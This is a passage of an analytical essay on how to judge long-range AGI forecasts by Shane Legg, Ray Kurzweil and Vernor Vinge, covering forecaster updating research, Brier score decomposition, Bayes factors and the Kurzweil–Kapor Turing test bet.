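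The model fits Kurzweil's 2029 date rather well. Naming a bold year can bring an unknown forecaster attention, which a well-known one can lose by taking the year back. Other people reinforce the incentive. When Kurzweil told Marcus that he had not revised 2029, Marcus, who predicts that AGI will not arrive by then, wrote "Kudos to him for staying strong to his position". This gracious reply rewarded Kurzweil for keeping his date, whatever his reasons were.

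Forecasters who miss can also protect their confidence with excuses. LeCompte lists seven that Tetlock's experts used, including that they had nearly been right, that an unlikely shock had intervened, and that the forecast was correct but early. Kurzweil's remark that his predictions were for decades, not single years, is a version of the last excuse. People who treat Gato, which came two years after the deadline, as confirming Legg's proto-AGI prediction are saying that he was nearly right. Either excuse may be true in a given case, but it becomes a problem when a forecaster accepts it for his own misses and would not accept it for a rival's.

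### What accurate forecasters did

Some evidence suggests that people who rarely change their forecasts are less accurate. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters on 481 questions from the same geopolitical tournament that Augenblick and Rabin used, which ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015. They recorded how often each person changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a single question couldn't affect both measures.

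The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The researchers split the forecasters at the median size and the median frequency of their changes.

| Changes to forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
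|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

A person with a fixed date most resembles the forecasters who made small, infrequent changes. Those forecasters were better calibrated than the ones who made large, frequent changes, but they were worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and their overall scores were slightly worse.

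The forecasters who took small steps did better partly because their first forecasts were better. They needed smaller corrections and seemed to know it. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with everybody's changes shrunk, accuracy got worse by up to 4 per cent. Enlarging the changes by 20 to 30 per cent improved it by only 0.3 per cent. So small steps result from good first forecasts, and advising people to move less would make them less accurate. Good background information also leads to smaller changes. Of two models that the website FiveThirtyEight ran for the 2016 US election, the one that included economic data as well as polls moved less.

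Re-entering the same number is the closest thing in the tournament to repeating an AGI date. People who did it more often were less accurate, but the effect was small. An untrained forecaster who repeated herself 37 per cent of the time could expect a Brier score of about 0.37, compared with 0.35 for one who almost never did. Among superforecasters working in teams, the link disappeared. The researchers had noted that a computer model might legitimately give the same probability two weeks running because good and bad news had cancelled out. Among people, though, how often they repeated a number was unrelated to their tendency to make small changes, so repeating was not simply an extreme form of cautious updating.

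These results are a shaky guide to AGI forecasts, because half the questions lasted 81 days or less and the comparison with Legg depends on how we scale that to seventeen years. The average volunteer made two forecasts on a question, and so revised once, typically by about 20 points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts, typically 11 points apart. If we count revisions per question, Legg's single revision of 15 points since 2011 is normal for a volunteer, while a superforecaster would have revised about once every four years. If we count revisions per year, Legg revised far less often than either group. Counting per question is fairer if about as much news arrives over the whole of a seventeen-year question as over a three-month one. That was plausible in 2012, but it has hardly been plausible since 2022.

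The tournament forecasters could also learn from their mistakes, since they answered 113 questions each on average and saw the results, whereas nobody has seen an AGI forecast resolve. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields where evidence comes in a few large pieces, such as clinical drug trials. AI research is partly like that, because a laboratory may release a model that can suddenly do something new. A good forecaster might therefore make a few large changes and be right to leave the forecast unchanged in between.

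Research on longer forecasts is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, written up in 2022 and 2023 by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, draws on work that began in 1988 and that they extended in 1997. It covers things that change slowly, which AI in the 2020s does not.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest using the way people update as a sign of skill when results are far off, as with disruptive technologies. They also discuss forecasts that nobody revises, such as the implicit predictions in some traditional medicine about how foods affect the body, which have stood for hundreds of years. People have certainly learned something about food in that time, so the researchers treat the lack of change as a reason for doubt. The same reasoning applies to an AGI date from 1999, though with less force, because a single date, unlike a whole body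 of medical advice, could survive new information by luck.

### Five tests

The research suggests what to look for in a forecaster's record. These five questions don't depend on whether the date comes true.

1. Did the forecaster say in advance what would change the date? Someone who did not can treat any outcome as support. Tetlock described political advisers after the Cold War as living in an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", according to a summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). Left and right had both misjudged the Soviet Union, and neither got any correction from events.
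2. Did the intermediate forecasts come true? If they did, the forecaster had less reason to move. If they failed and the date stayed, something else must have made up for it, and he should be able to say what.
3. Did the spread and the reasons change sensibly? A range of years should usually narrow as the deadline approaches, and an argument should change when one of its premises fails.
4. Did the definition hold? A person can keep a year by changing what is supposed to happen in it.
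5. Did strong evidence finally move the credence? A resilient forecaster needs more evidence than others before she moves, but there must be some amount that would do it.

The most informative tests are whether a forecaster commits to conditions for changing his mind and whether he then honours them. An anchored forecaster can easily keep his definition of AGI and can get intermediate forecasts right by luck, but he will rarely pass both of these tests.

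| Test | Legg | Kurzweil | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said in advance what would change the date | Partly. He named milestones that would mean AGI was near, but none that would delay it | Partly. He gave a rule for delays and did not apply it | Largely. He listed signs that it was not coming |
| Intermediate forecasts | Fairly good, but some about two years late | Poor for 2009 and worse for 2019 | Few, and mixed |
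| Spread and reasons | The spread narrowed and the reasons stayed the same | No spread, and the same argument after hardware slowed | No probabilities, though he added a strong objection in 2003 |
| Definition | Roughly held | Changed | Held, but vague |
| Strong evidence moved the credence | Once, upwards | He became certain, after good news | No way to tell |

### Vinge

Vinge did best on the test that the other two found hardest. While he still expected superhuman intelligence, he published a list of signs that would suggest it was not coming. A forecaster defending a reputation has little reason to give critics such a list.

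It is also easy to excuse him for not revising his forecast, because the statements in his record end in 2007, only two years into his window.

Vinge can be faulted for risking so little. He gave a 26-year window with no probability, and he left it unchanged when he added a strong objection in 2003. His forecast seems robust mainly because he made it long before the evidence arrived and died before anyone could press him on it, which is much weaker support than passing a test.

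### Kurzweil

Kurzweil expected something like today's software when few researchers did. He predicted wide use of neural networks, and he kept his 2029 date through a decade when it made him look foolish. If he was like the person with 1,000 tosses, his century of data outweighed a few bad years for chips. Events since 2020 have made his date look more plausible.

However, he did not follow his own rule for adjusting the date. Under that rule, which he gave in 2000, a thousandfold error about the brain would delay the date by nine years, and computers that fall short of his forecast should delay it in the same way. The 250-fold shortfall in 2019 would therefore have moved the date back about seven years, from 2029 to 2036.

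He could have answered with a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power, such as Carlsmith's, or argued that companies with billions of dollars no longer need cheap computers. The second answer is good, but someone whose reasons have changed should expect his date or his confidence to change a little too, unless the new argument happens to give exactly the same year.

His confidence did change in 2026, when he said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029. He had barely changed his view when the hardware trend failed, but the success of language models made him certain, which looks like the behavior of Tetlock's hedgehogs. Someone who treats evidence this way will end up sure of his date in almost any world where AI makes some progress, so his certainty is weak evidence for the date. He had also changed his target, despite what he told Marcus.

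Of the three forecasters' dates, Kurzweil's unchanged one looks most like anchoring. That is a judgement about how he kept the date, which could still be a good one even if he kept it for bad reasons.

### Legg

It is less surprising than it seems that Legg kept the same forecast up to 2023. Under his narrow 2009 probability distribution, he needed almost no favourable evidence to arrive at the 50 per cent he gave Patel. Most of his milestones had been reached, though late, and his reasons in 2023 were the same as in 2009. This is the best argument that his forecast was robust.

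That defence works only if he was right to be so confident in 2009, which Shulman doubted. On the wider range from his 2011 interview, his date could stay the same only if the boom made up for the years without AGI. It is hard to defend both the width of his forecast and the fact that it never changed, because someone with an appropriate amount of doubt in 2011 would have had much more to learn from the next twelve years.

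Legg's forecast is harder to justify after 2023 on either curve. By the end of 2025 the narrow one gives 34 per cent, but he told Fry 50 per cent that December. Greenblatt had lowered his forecast during 2025, and in 2026 other forecasters moved their dates earlier. Legg's number did not move with either change and was still 50 per cent in mid-September 2026, when CNA reported his comments at the launch of an institute that his company had set up to discuss AGI.

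Ten weeks later he moved to 65. This is evidence that he was responding to events, because someone merely repeating a number would not have changed it. But since one remarkable autumn was enough to change his credence, it is hard to argue that it had been resilient enough to stay the same through everything from 2012 to 2025.

The direction of the change also matters. Raising the probability of a date he had held since 2009 made his earlier judgement look better, so it did not harm his reputation. The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model is reluctant to change course when doing so would make his earlier judgement look poor. Tetlock's hedgehogs barely moved when they were wrong, but moved 80 per cent of the way when they were right.

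Suppose that Legg is equally likely to be a forecaster who weighs all the evidence, one who responds mainly to good news, or one who repeats his number regardless. Suppose also that the chance of such an increase in November was 60 per cent for the first type, 50 for the second and 5 for the third. By this rough calculation, the probabilities after the increase are about 52, 43 and 4 per cent, which nearly rules out the third type but barely separates the other two.

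Legg's 50 per cent forecast in December 2025 separates the three kinds of forecaster better. A careful forecaster who weighs all the evidence might have had a one in two chance of keeping that figure, given how the year had gone and what he knew from inside Google DeepMind. One who discounts bad news would have had a nine in ten chance, and one who repeats himself would have been certain to keep it. Updating on this evidence gives a probability of about 38 per cent for the careful forecaster, 56 for the one who discounts bad news and 6 for the one who repeats himself. The inputs are guesses, and a reader who thinks 2025 was a good year for AI would put the careful forecaster first. But on these figures, Legg seems to have responded to the evidence and probably gave more weight to encouraging news than to the years that passed without AGI.

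## Can a single unchanged date ever be shown to be calibrated?

A single unchanged date cannot be shown to be calibrated, because calibration describes a set of forecasts and one date can only turn out right or wrong. If a forecaster gives one event a 50 per cent chance, the observed frequency will be 0 or 100 per cent, and neither matches the forecast. Even 25 unrelated forecasts of 50 per cent would be a weak check, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see from 8 to 17 of them come true.

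### Murphy's three terms

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate calibration from discrimination in a forecaster's Brier score. Scores here are half those on the older scale that the tournament researchers used, so someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the result:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

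The terms are calculated from forecasts grouped by the probability given. For each group, P is that probability, f is the share of the group's events that happened, and w is the group's share of all forecasts. F is the share of all events that happened.

Reliability = sum over groups of w × (f − P)²

Resolution = sum over groups of w × (f − F)²

Uncertainty = F × (1 − F)

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

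Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. The first gives every event a 50 per cent chance. The second sorts the events into two groups of 50, giving each event in one group an 80 per cent chance and each event in the other a 20 per cent chance. In the first group 40 events happen, and in the second 10 happen. The third person uses the same groups but gives chances of 100 and 0 per cent.

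| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The person who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. The overconfident forecaster does better because knowing which events were likelier improved his score more than his calibration error worsened it. Like the person who always says 50 per cent, a forecaster who never revises can be calibrated and still score badly.

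Weather researchers have measured how much worse a constant forecast can score than one that varies. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe scored 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, which it was about half the time. Forecasting 50 per cent every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, while forecasts that combined seven climate models scored 0.19.

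Murphy's formula can't show whether a single forecast is well calibrated. With one event, uncertainty and resolution are both zero, so the formula counts the whole score as calibration error. If AGI arrives by the end of 2029, Kurzweil's "certainly" gets a perfect score of zero and a careful person who said 70 per cent gets 0.09, but this wouldn't show that Kurzweil was better calibrated.

Adding each man's other forecasts doesn't help much, because most of those forecasts came without probabilities. Volunteers judged 42 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or weakly true. He would be very well calibrated if he had thought each one 42 per cent likely, but poorly calibrated if he had thought each one 86 per cent likely, which is the success rate he claims.

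### Scoring a forecast over many years

A forecast that someone repeats for years can be scored, even if its calibration can't be measured. The usual method is to average its Brier scores at regular intervals. For example, if several people stated the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 at the end of every year from 2011 to 2027, each person's score would be the average of 17 Brier scores.

| Forecast | Score if AGI arrives in 2028 | Score if it has not arrived by then |
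|---|---|---|
| 50% every year | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rising evenly from 20% to 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Legg: 50%, then 65% from 2026 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Legg's 2011 percentiles, updated only for years without AGI | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who rises from 20 to 80 per cent has a higher average squared error than the one who stays at 50, even if AGI arrives. Her last forecast has a much smaller error than his, 0.04 against 0.25, but her early forecasts raise her average. If someone's forecasts average 50 per cent over the years, their average squared error is 0.25 plus the variance of the forecasts, whether or not AGI arrives. On one question, averaging over time therefore favours a person who keeps the same forecast over one whose forecasts vary around the same average.

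That advantage disappears over many questions if the updating is good. Suppose a forecaster starts every question at 50 per cent, moves to 80 or 20 on new evidence halfway through, and is perfectly calibrated at each figure. Her average score is about 0.21, but on one question in five the evidence misleads her and she scores 0.45. It would take nearly thirty independent questions to show with reasonable confidence that she is better than someone who always stays at 50. Whether AGI arrives by 2028 is only one question, and it might be one on which careful updating scores worse than never updating.

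The choice of benchmark also matters, and Siegert warns that the long-run average is often a poor one when the thing being forecast has a trend. For European summer temperatures, a forecast based on the previous summer had an average error of 0.18 degrees, against 0.22 for the long-run average. For a repeated AGI date, a sensible benchmark is the forecaster's own original distribution, updated only for the years without AGI, as in the last row of the table. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, Legg will have done worse than this benchmark. If it arrives that year, he will have done much better by keeping his number.

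The method also treats a near miss as a complete miss, so a forecast of 65 per cent by 2028 gets the same score whether AGI arrives in January 2029 or in 2090. The continuous ranked probability score, which Siegert also discusses, is better because it uses the whole distribution. It adds up the squared errors for every possible deadline, so the result is in years, and lower is better. Legg's 2009 curve would score about 1.8 years if AGI arrived in mid-2029 and 14 if it arrived in mid-2045. A 2009 forecast that spread the probability evenly over the next hundred years would score about 18 and 10 in those two cases.

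### What a hit or a miss would prove

That evenly spread forecast is also a useful baseline for measuring how much evidence a hit would provide. The baseline assigns a 1 per cent chance to each of the hundred years after a forecast was made. The table shows the Bayes factor for each man's forecast against this baseline.

Kurzweil published no distribution, so the table uses two of the 1999 forecasts imagined earlier for him, the bell curve and the constant yearly chance. For Vinge it again uses a 90 per cent chance spread evenly over his window. The table assumes that the same event would fulfil all three men's forecasts, which is lenient on Vinge because he was forecasting something smarter than a human.

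| Forecast | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2029 | No arrival by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 curve | 6.5 in favour | 5.4 in favour | 6.8 against |
| Legg, 2011 percentiles | 3.8 in favour | 3.4 in favour | 2.5 against |
| Kurzweil, bell curve | 9.4 in favour | 13 in favour | 28 against |
| Kurzweil, same chance every year | 1.2 in favour | 1.2 in favour | 1.5 against |
| Vinge | 3.5 in favour | 3.5 in favour | About 12 against |

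If AGI arrives in 2027, Legg's forecast could fairly be called right, but he may only have been lucky. Suppose a reader in 2009 thought there was a one in ten chance that Legg knew something the rival did not. A Bayes factor of 6.5 would raise that to about 42 per cent, so the reader should still think luck slightly more likely. A hit for Vinge would prove less, because he gave himself a 26-year window.

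If AGI arrived in 2029, Kurzweil would have the year exactly right and Legg would have missed the deadline he gave Patel. But Legg's 2009 distribution would have done nearly as well as if AGI had come in 2027, so anyone judging him by it would count this as a success.

If AGI has not arrived by 2035, Kurzweil's forecast will clearly have failed, because he said "at the latest", and so will Vinge's, whose window closes in 2030. Whether Legg's has failed depends on which of his forecasts we use. His 2009 curve gave about an 11 per cent chance of a delay that long, but his 2011 percentiles gave 30 per cent, which would make the delay unsurprising.

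If AGI arrives on Kurzweil's date, that could count for a factor of 13 or almost nothing, depending on what he believed in 1999. Nobody can establish afterwards what he believed, and he would have an incentive to say he had a bell curve in mind.

If AGI arrived in 2027 and all three men turned out to be right, their combined factor would probably be closer to 9 than to 214, because their forecasts were not independent. Legg drew on Kurzweil's book, and Vinge started from similar estimates of the brain's computing power. If the forecasts had been independent, their factors could be multiplied (6.5 × 9.4 × 3.5, or about 214), and the result would be very strong evidence that people can see AGI coming decades ahead.

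### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Scoring a forecast or computing a Bayes factor requires people to agree on whether AGI has arrived. One of the three forecasters, Kurzweil, wrote down how to decide. In April 2002 he agreed the terms of a bet with Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives Kapor's side as "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

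*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a committee or send someone, and together they choose a third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and each of the foils for two hours apiece, 24 hours of interviews in all, and every candidate may invent a life story. The computer has to pass two tests:

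- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

This is much clearer than most AGI forecasts, but it leaves much to the committee's judgment. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would finish in the top two of four about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. With a one-half chance in each trial, it has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one of three and a 13 per cent chance of passing all three.

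The definition of a human is even odder. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, and the rules list using an external computer as an example of enhancement. Kurzweil said of his smartphone on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, "I'm already much smarter than I would otherwise be if I didn't have this." If using a smartphone counts as enhancement, few people may be eligible to judge.

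An April 2026 copy of the bet's page shows no winner, and the computer has until the end of 2029. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one if he pays for it. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a computer will win him the bet at 85 per cent (Barnett, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). The site's median date for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was then May 2029, which implies only a little over 50 per cent by the same deadline. The difference seems to come mostly from how demanding people expect each test to be.

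### Has a machine already passed?

Several recent studies claim that a machine has passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Without those instructions the figure was 36 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In a 15-minute version with the newer GPT-5, interrogators picked the machine 59 per cent of the time.

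In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and the interrogator mistook the machine for the person in only one of 37 games. They suspect that machines passed earlier tests because the games were short. But they used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much older than 2026 systems, so their result is weak evidence about those systems.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, come closest to the length that Kurzweil and Kapor wanted. They ran 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes in Finnish and let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions. They expected the judges to identify it as a machine, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

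Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. That criterion is easier to meet in a small study than in a large one. On their scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is always right, the judges scored 0.03, but with 36 games the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about twice as often as wrong.

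Kurzweil would not accept most of these results. He said on the podcast that a valid test lasts for hours and has a judge who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science students for that reason.

It is unclear whether expertise would help. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' self-reported knowledge of language models and their accuracy. In Finland, judges who looked for colloquial language were wrong more often than right, while those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better, though that could be chance.

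In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test, and Kurzweil rejected the claim. He had predicted in his 2005 book that knowledgeable observers would debunk the early claims, "probably including myself", according to The Verge Today's *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed*. His rejection counts in his favour, because accepting the result would have suited him.

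Bergen says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that the models succeeded by making the mistakes a person would make. If a computer passes under the bet's rules in 2029, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast will have come true, but a different test will still be needed for his 2024 forecast of a machine that can do any cognitive task an educated person can.

### When people disagree about the arrival

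The dispute over whether AGI has already arrived affects the three records differently, and it matters much more for a forecaster with a narrow distribution. Some researchers date AGI to the language models of 2023, Nvidia's chief executive dates it to 2026, and others say it hasn't happened. Legg's 2009 curve would give a factor of between 5 and 7 over the evenly spread rival for arrival in any year from 2023 to 2029. The bell curve for Kurzweil would give a factor of 1.3 for arrival in 2023 and 13 for arrival in 2029.

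CNA reported that Legg's company defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds closer to what he calls full AGI than to the minimal AGI he expects by 2028, so his forecast could come true even if AGI, by the company's definition, has not arrived.

Money makes it harder to agree on what AGI means. Temtsin and colleagues point to the dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over the term in their $13 billion contract. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article in *Science* in August 2026 argued that evaluators should stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Other measures may be more useful, but all three forecasts compare machines with people, so checking them requires that comparison.

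Legg's proposed test includes a search for weak points that takes months, so nobody could know on the day whether a system had met a deadline. If a company finished a system in November 2028 and it passed the test the following spring, Legg's supporters would date AGI to 2028, and his critics would reply that nobody had shown it by then. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided this problem in their bet by requiring a computer to pass a Turing test, not just exist, before the end of 2029.
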